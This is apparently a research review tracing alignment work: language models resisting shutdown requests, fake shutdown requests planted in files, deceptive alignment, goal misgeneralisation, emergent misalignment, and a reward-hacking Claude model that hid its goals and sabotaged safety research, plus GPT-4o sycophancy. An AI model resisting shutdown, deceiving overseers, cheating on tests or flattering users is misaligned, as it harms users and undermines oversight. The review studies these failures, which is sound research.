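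Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought ambiguous instructions were the more likely cause. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1,000 times with each set of instructions. The model obeyed immediately in 7% of runs with the original instructions, in 84% when the team warned it in advance to accept a shutdown, and in 100% when the instructions stated that the shutdown mattered more than the maths. It still obeyed every time when told that a newer model would replace it. The 7% figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the team counted any delay as disobedience, including a pause to look at the files. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle.

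These results are strong evidence against a fixed survival drive in those models. In the discussion under the post, one critic replied that a survival drive was never the main concern. The critic argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing what Omohundro predicted, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut that happens to be useful. A defender of the team's reading answered that a model that pursues only the goals in its instructions is much easier to control than one with goals of its own, since people can tell it that shutdown comes first. I think the critic is right about what the theory predicts, because in all the formal models above, agents resist shutdown to complete a task. The clarified prompt tells the model to put shutdown first, much as a utility function can give shutdown absolute priority, and the defender is right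 that, for now, such instructions usually work.

Models don't always stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted requests to stop into recordings of software work and tested seven newer models 63,000 times. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of trials on two programming benchmarks and in 1.4% of trials based on real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate for any model on any of the three was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. On the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply in 18.2% of trials with the unambiguous request "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task".

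Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. In the developers' sessions, 18.5% of them came from models that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Failures are harder to excuse when the model has already confirmed that the request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues let the models do this by checking a digital signature, and 61% of the failures in those sessions came after the check had succeeded. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request but postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted its work.

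Without the signature check, non-compliance on one benchmark rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. But a model that obeys every request is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. This is another case of prompt injection, and it shows that a usable off switch also needs a way to verify who is pressing it. Orseau and Armstrong had mentioned a digitally signed message in passing, but the theoretical work mostly assumes that the right person controls the switch.

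### One problem, several difficulties

| Approach | Why switching off is difficult | What the approach takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Shutdown and ordinary work are rarely worth exactly the same | Programmers can write down both utility functions |
| Preference gaps | Any preference for a longer run is a reason to interfere | Training can produce the gaps, and the lost performance is acceptable |
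| Off-switch game | The robot is too sure of what people want | The robot aims at the person's real utility, and the person usually judges well |
| Safe interruptibility | Interruptions distort learning | The reward is correct |
| Tests on language models | Models put an unfinished task before a request to stop | The goal comes from the prompt |

Armstrong helped write both the 2015 paper on corrigibility, which used decision theory, and the paper on interruptions, which used reinforcement learning. This comparison is more useful than most because his interest in the problem and his friends in the field can hardly have changed much in a year, and neither paper required access to an advanced model. Yet the interruptions paper leaves out the machines that an agent might build, which were central to the corrigibility paper. The change of methods is a likelier explanation than self-selection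 or social ties, although Armstrong also had a different co-author and may have deliberately chosen a narrower question.

The researchers all began with the same worry, whatever their methods, but the methods determined which part of the problem looked difficult and therefore what counted as a solution. An agent that satisfied Orseau and Armstrong could still fail Soares and colleagues' fourth criterion. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score on their tests by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. Their tests cover only goals supplied in a prompt, and they warn that a model with goals it picked up in training might resist more.

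## Goals that models learn without anyone specifying them

None of the groups' standard models could describe how a network acquires a goal in training. Decision theorists give an agent a utility function from the start, and economists also take its preferences as given, so neither group's models explain how training could produce a goal. In reinforcement learning, the reward is outside the agent. Training adjusts a network until it earns reward, and the finished network may then behave as if it had a goal. The usual theory of reinforcement learning identifies the best policy for a given reward, but it doesn't predict what a trained network will aim for in a situation it has never encountered.

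### Optimization daemons

The first people to state the problem were thinking about evolution and ideal agents, not about a system they had trained. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, raised a similar idea on a mailing list on 31 December 2003, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. The best-known early version is Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which the self-taught Yudkowsky probably published in 2016.

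Yudkowsky's example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of its DNA, and one result was a brain that makes its own plans. People's goals matched reproductive success fairly well until people began to share ideas and very quickly gained new abilities. Yudkowsky called such a by-product of optimisation a daemon. He worried mainly that a very advanced AI would optimise its own internal parts and lose control to one of them, though the systems of the time seemed too weak for this.

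Christiano published a related argument the same year. He started from AIXI's method of prediction, which favours short programs. Some of these programs simulate whole universes, in which agents may evolve. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that those agents could have preferences about our world and try to influence the predictions. As in Yudkowsky's argument, a search for something useful can turn up something with its own aims. Christiano's argument is strange, and one critic writes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that it never made sense to them.

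Christiano was then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a system trained on some cases will do on others. He told AXRP that he completed it in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI. He later linked to the daemons page when explaining why it might be impossible to align ordinary machine learning systems. Jessica Taylor at MIRI asked in February 2017 whether daemons were a problem for ideal agents, MIRI's usual subject.

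### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turned these scattered remarks into a full argument about machine learning. MIRI supported the work, and Scott Garrabrant, one of the paper's five authors, had also co-written *Embedded Agency*.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer that searches through possible settings of a network. If it settles on a network that also searches through plans in this way, that network is a second optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

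To show why training might produce one, they use a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the network will face N situations that each need a different response. Training can tune the responses directly, but it must divide its effort among all N. Alternatively, it can find a network that does x bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. Finding such a network costs f(x) bits:

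bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits, and that finding a network whose own search supplies 20 bits in each situation uses 300 of them. With 10 situations, direct tuning supplies 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, while the searching network gets 700/10 + 20 = 90, so direct tuning does better. With 100 situations, direct tuning supplies only 10 bits for each, while the searching network gets 7 + 20 = 27. The more varied the task, the more training favours a network that can work things out for itself. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

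Training scores only what a network does, so it cannot directly set the objective of the network's search. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent with the goal of reaching doors and one with the goal of reaching red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would go to the furniture as skillfully as it had gone to the doors.

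Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training may favour the wrong objective because that objective is simpler to pursue. Evolution, for example, could much more easily make stubbed toes hurt than produce a child who cared only about spreading its genes. That child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates outer alignment, the problem of giving the training algorithm the objective people intend, from inner alignment, the problem of giving the network the same objective as the training algorithm. It treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. A deceptively aligned network is capable and has a different objective, but it understands what training rewards and does it only as a means to its own ends, so good results in training would not be evidence of a good objective.

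### The objection to explicit search

Hubinger and colleagues had applied the decision theorist's model of an agent, which has a written objective and searches for the best action, to the inside of a neural network. They knew this was an assumption, and said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe behaviour they feared. "Optimizer" also had no precise definition, so it was hard to tell whether a given network was one. They offered no experiments, and thought that producing a mesa-optimizer with the systems of 2019 would probably require an artificial set-up.

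Later researchers objected that the basic failure does not depend on search. A network that had learned only habits for approaching red things would also fail in the maze with blue doors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore extends the analysis to networks that do not plan, while treating planning networks as a useful source of intuitions. The objection is sound for the maze but has less force against deceptive alignment, because a network that behaves well in order to get something later needs some ability to plan.

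The paper's vocabulary therefore reflects its authors' methods. Those methods also helped them state the mismatch, because the authors were used to asking what an agent's objective is. Three years later, Turner argued that reward does not automatically become a trained agent's aim.

### Coins, keys and bad guides

The first experiments studied how agents behaved, not what was going on inside the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the level skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

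An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so the raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a retest in which such an agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

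The researchers saw similar failures in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, an agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

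Even in these small programs, it is hard to say what the goal is. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the two behaved as if they had different goals, neither of which involved the coin. The actor went straight through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, as if its goal was to move right. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, as if the goal was to touch it.

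This differs from reward hacking. OpenAI's boat-racing agent went in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. The CoinRun agent misses the coin and earns nothing. Its reward matched what its designers wanted, so fixing the reward would not help.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By its definition, a model has misgeneralized its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting but competently does something else. The definition doesn't require the model to search or to represent a goal. The competence requirement excludes ordinary failures of ability, such as when one agent got stuck after Shah and colleagues turned its view of the world upside down.

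Shah and colleagues tested an agent, built by other researchers, that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although its input included the penalties. In another test, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, each with questions about the unknown values before the answer. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced a question about the value of 6. This test involved no reinforcement learning, so the problem is not specific to systems trained with rewards.

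Their most realistic example, and the least certain, is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question, because its training contained few harmful requests. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred that answer, in which case the reward was wrong. It is easy to tell a bad reward from a badly learned goal in a game with one coin, but much harder when the reward comes from people's judgments.

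Shah and colleagues also caution that many of the examples were designed to fail, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. More varied training fixed several of them, including CoinRun, but only because the experimenters already knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the framework shows training could produce either the intended goal or another one, but can't be used to predict which.

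### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. They found this by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They had trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer never mentioned. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, recommended dangerous activities without any warning or expressed admiration for Nazis.

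*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) describes several comparisons that narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same flawed code had almost none when users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The effect therefore depended on giving bad code to someone who didn't know it was bad. Greater obedience doesn't explain the effect either, since the model still refused most harmful requests.

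GPT-4o sometimes gave misaligned answers, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them much more often. Rates in later work vary widely with the model, the data and the test. *Position* (2026) cites a rate of 4.01% after training on misaligned code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers reached 40% with a fairly small model.

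Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the result. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, those researchers did not expect it, although some people on Twitter later said it was obvious. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up, cites the same survey when it describes the effect as "highly unexpected". Evans himself called it only a "little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and said he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect. The lack of a known prediction is better evidence than the survey that the effect was unexpected, because anyone who had published such a prediction had good reason to point it out.

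The result is consistent with the 2019 argument, which did not predict it. A model that writes flawed code could be malicious only in Python or malicious in general, just as an agent that reaches red doors could want doors or want red things. Evans thinks the model learns general malice partly because it is more common. A model learns about characters from the text it reads, and few people in that text are malicious only when they write Python. Suppose a generally malicious character is 100 times as likely as one who is malicious only in code. Both would write the flawed code, so even 6,000 examples of it would leave the odds at 100 to 1. A neural network does not literally calculate these odds, and Evans says that nobody has a full explanation.

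### Looking for the persona

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this account inside the network. They first reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When someone needed money quickly, one model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the score rewarded wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a set of written examples, which suggests that general malice was already easy for the model to reach.

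They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. From 2.1 million latents, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and added each one to the original model. Ten had a strong effect on misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model talk like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models.

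The latent also worked as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. This was a success for a tool that had performed worse than a linear probe at Google DeepMind, and Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. They also admit that the case was relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour they wanted to explain.

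Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such features come from. They found similar features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models with public weights. Amplifying a single feature raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

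Other results fit the account less well. *Position* reports that models trained on harmless but unusual tastes also gave misaligned answers, at rates of 5.88% for a dataset of aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for one of scatological preferences. Both rates were slightly higher than the rate for misaligned code. Either these tastes also suggest a bad character, or the test detects something other than malice.

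Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misbehaviour from the insecure-code model by training it on just 120 examples of good code, but later papers also raise doubts about such fixes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the experimenters could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate is a poor measure, because two models with the same rate can behave badly in quite different ways, and a model with a low rate can still have changed a great deal.

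### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking makes it harder to avoid emergent misalignment by keeping bad examples out of the training data, because the model produces the bad examples itself.

Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding problems. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which looks for malicious or illegal suggestions, but they were more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. Their toxic persona latent was also more active than before. If the researchers had used only the main test, they would have concluded that cheating had no wider effect.

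Researchers at Anthropic found broader effects in a more realistic experiment, which Evans described to 80,000 Hours. They gave a Claude model their standard training in coding but included some tasks on which it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it developed bad behaviours unrelated to code. When asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then replied that its goal was to be helpful. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

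In this case nobody chose malicious data. Reinforcement learning researchers had studied this kind of reward flaw since 2016, but they had mostly treated the damage as confined to the task, as when a boat circles a lagoon and loses a race. A language model that cheats on a test may also learn something about what kind of character it is, which could affect its behavior on other tasks.

### Whether one field would have got there alone

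Reinforcement learning researchers had come close to the idea of a misgeneralized goal. Langosco and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh and others with the comparison to evolution, and with the point that an agent of limited ability often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a substitute reward. In that setting, a designer might choose to provide the substitute. Image recognition researchers also knew that networks rely on accidental features, such as the background of a photograph. But people in both fields usually treated all failures in new settings alike, and did not distinguish an agent that gets stuck from one that heads efficiently for the wrong place.

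The theorists made that distinction, and some proposed experiments, but a mixed group was the first to run them. Langosco and colleagues met through AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers work together on research projects. They adapted a set of games that reinforcement learning researchers had released in 2019, and took two of their designs from forum posts by Hubinger and Matthew Barnett. Laurent Orseau, who had written about safe interruptibility with Armstrong, joined them later. The games are small, so a lack of access to advanced models does not explain why nobody had run these tests before.

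Without the theorists, someone would probably still have noticed an agent running past a coin, but would have reported it as poor generalisation. The theorists' proposals might have stayed on the forum longer without the games. Either group would have taken longer alone, though perhaps only by a few years. The question has since moved into learning theory, which suits it better and is the subject in which Christiano took his doctorate. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* groups hidden optimisers with other failures of learning.

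Emergent misalignment is harder to attribute to any combination of fields. Timing mattered, because training on insecure code affected weaker models much less. Evans suspects that weaker models do not fully understand why hiding a flaw from a beginner is bad. The discovery also depended on asking a model trained on insecure code which historical figures it would invite to dinner. An engineer who wanted better code would have had no reason to ask that. Evans runs a nonprofit that studies how language models behave, much as a psychologist might, and its habit of asking unrelated questions seems to have mattered more than any theory of goals. After his team reported the effect, interpretability researchers had a plausible explanation within about four months.

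## The people who rate and use the models

The CoinRun agent had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal. A chatbot's reward comes largely from people, who can reward the wrong thing. Using a chatbot every day can also change what people want.

### Raters as a source of truth

The standard formula for training chatbots on human ratings treats both disagreement among raters and their mistakes as random error. Random errors do little damage because they cancel out over many ratings, but biases that raters share do not cancel out. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one that would help them more. Developers would know that share to within about 10 percentage points after 100 ratings, and to within 1 point after 10,000. The reward model would still score the flattering answer higher, because the extra ratings make the estimate of raters' preferences more precise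 without correcting their bias.

Machine learning researchers knew that a system could fool its raters, as a simulated hand did when it hovered between the camera and an object. They classified this as reward hacking, and few of them ran experiments on the raters.

### What psychologists already knew

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells this story and adds that in the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people prefer computers that flatter them. Psychologists have studied confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for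 what one already believes, since at least 1960. Automation researchers knew about overreliance long before the Tesla crash in Florida.

None of these people needed access to a language model, so by the test used for the other groups, this was a blind spot in machine learning. Psychologists had a gap in their knowledge too, because most experiments on people and computers lasted a single session and revealed little about what happens when someone talks to the same system for months.

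### Irving and Askell's warning

In February 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that developers who want to train AI to do what people want must study people. Raters have biases, often lack the knowledge to judge an answer, and cannot think for long about each one. An AI trained on their answers might have no standard of truth other than the raters' judgments of what is best.

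Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. A good judge could reach conclusions this way that they would never have reached alone, but a judge with a strong confirmation bias would reward whichever system exploited it. Since AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell suggested having people play both debaters and the judge. They had tried this informally, and in one debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the lying debater because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judges ask questions, and every judge picked the honest side.

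Irving trained in computer science and Askell in philosophy, and they admitted to a "lack of experience outside of ML". Their announcement on OpenAI's website said that the company was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists. Six years later, *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) listed cognitive science, in a section by Irving, among the areas that AISI would fund because it thought the safety community underrated them.

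In their 2019 paper, Irving and Askell also kept part of the assumption they criticised. They saw raters as unreliable instruments that training and careful selection could improve, and did not ask how the AI might affect the person using it. They wrote that "the algorithms may change; humans will not", meaning that findings about people would outlast any particular training method.

Machine learning researchers soon began to measure sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what pleases them at the expense of the truth or their interests. Ethan Perez and colleagues published tests for it in 2022, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied it further in 2023. Kirk and colleagues cite both when they say that flattery can be a by-product of training a model to win approval. These early tests checked whether a model agreed with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". They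 would miss a model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you", because that reply flatters the user by contradicting them.

### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

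A week later, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It describes four kinds of checks before a release.

| Check | What it covers | What happened with this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model feels right to experienced staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
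| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | None tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Ratings and usage among a small group of real users | Users seemed to like it |

The safety tests mostly covered dangers posed by the user, but this update put the user at risk.

OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs-based reward gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the same scores make the flattering answer win by 7.2 to 6.8.

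OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over its testers' unease, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". Its written rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no pre-release test measured it. The company promised to add one, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to consider letting volunteers try new versions early. It also admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

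The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled the team because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This is a more definite objection than a feeling that something was slightly off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. This count cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

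The trouble also started before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were getting emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the previous version therefore cannot have solved the whole problem.

### Does flattery change people's judgment?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

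In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

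Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so they can't say whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. Two economists, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), asked that question in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Even so, the two sides moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together, when they should have moved apart if the chatbot was reinforcing people's leanings. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the two sides to move apart.

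The likely reason is that even a slanted adviser mentions facts and objections that people had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery makes advice worse. Users also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. But Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery to criticism, so people may like moderate flattery best. The two experiments differ most in subject. Dividing $3 does not threaten anyone's self-image the way a quarrel with a friend does, so Conlon and Schwardmann's results may not carry over to such quarrels.

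People can become more confident without changing what they choose. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Someone who thinks the rule is "numbers that rise by two" when it is really "any rising numbers" will never find out they are wrong if a chatbot supplies only examples such as 4, 6, 8. People who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, which is a small effect. They also discovered the rule less often than people who saw random examples of it.

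It is less clear that experienced users can correct for flattery. In a model by Conlon and Schwardmann, users discount what a chatbot tells them if they know how sycophantic it is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a similar idealised user who knows that the chatbot may flatter but not how much. Such users fall into false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting ones, but some still do.

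### Attachment over a month

In its first explanation of the April update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured how misleading such feedback can be. They borrowed a technique from interpretability, adding or subtracting a direction in a model's internal activity, to make five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

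After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people with a friendly version became more attached to it. They were more interested in having an AI companion in future and reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret about that. People with a friendly version had no better emotional and social health than people with a cold one. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the friendly versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 people.

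People became most attached to moderately friendly versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of friendliness. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly model a month later.

Other studies are less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, felt sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Fang and colleagues also found that people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent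 than people who chose their own. In Kirk and Davidson's trial, however, emotional conversations led to more reliance than political ones. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that active users grew more attached to the AI but did not report significantly more dependency.

### Alignment or product safety?

Kirk and colleagues had argued before this trial that alignment must cover the relationship between a user and an AI. Alignment researchers have usually assumed, to keep the problem manageable, that a person's goals are stable and exist independently of the AI. If an AI companion changes what its user wants, it can fully satisfy the user and still do harm. Kirk and colleagues call one version of this social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the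 expense of the user's well-being.

Their argument also complicates relying on an off switch for safety. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot is safe because the person will switch it off if its plan is bad. But users of AI companions have reported heartbreak when a company changed the product and grief when a service closed. Users who love an AI will object to switching it off, even if the AI itself doesn't resist.

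A more modest view is that this is ordinary product safety. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". The company released a faulty product, withdrew it within days and improved its tests, without needing a new theory of alignment. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests of behaviour before release, an idea familiar from other industries.

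Product safety deals well with the April update, whose faults were obvious within a weekend. It can also deal with slow harms, and a four-week trial at five strengths looks a lot like a drug trial. Deciding what to measure is harder. A doctor can check whether a drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure, but if someone wants an AI friend only after a month with one, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they are better off. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence, and a company that tried to protect users from their own wishes could easily become paternalistic.

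### Methods or commercial incentives?

Researchers' methods probably explain most of the slow start. University researchers, who had no product to sell, used the same formula as the companies. That formula scores answers but has no term for their effect on the reader. Irving and Askell, who saw part of the problem, said they needed help designing the experiments.

By 2025 this explanation is much weaker. Tests for sycophancy had existed for more than two years. Four of Fang's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and their paper on emotional dependence is dated 25 March 2025, a month before the update. OpenAI had people who understood the problem but had not given them a say in what it released, and the company says its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

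Commercial incentives are the obvious reason OpenAI released the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes enormous pressure on the company to justify its valuation. A product that people keep returning to helps justify it. But OpenAI's standard of proof led to the same decision, because a company that trusts numbers will follow A/B test results over a tester's unquantified unease, even if nobody is thinking about revenue. The two causes are hard to separate because the tests measured what the business wanted.

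The incentive also seems to have limits. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy over time, and their users did not want more of it. Kirk and Davidson's team, by contrast, rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. If companies are competing for users' affection, they are more likely to do it through warmth than through outright flattery, and a test for sycophancy would not detect this.

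## Many AI systems and a gradual loss of human influence

The GPT-4o update involved one company and one model, and most alignment research is on that scale or smaller. The off-switch game, for example, has one robot and one person. Economists study many actors at once, but their usual models of work and growth assume that courts enforce contracts, owners keep their property and governments continue to serve their citizens. Neither group could therefore use its standard models to ask whether people as a whole can still lose control of their future if every AI system does roughly what its owner wants.

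### Harm that no single agent causes

Political scientists were early to see part of this problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. One of their examples was an accident, the Uber crash in Arizona. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking because they feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence without any accident or misuse. If it helps two countries find each other's missile submarines, each becomes less sure that it could retaliate, and so has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such risks structural, because they arise from the incentives everyone faces.

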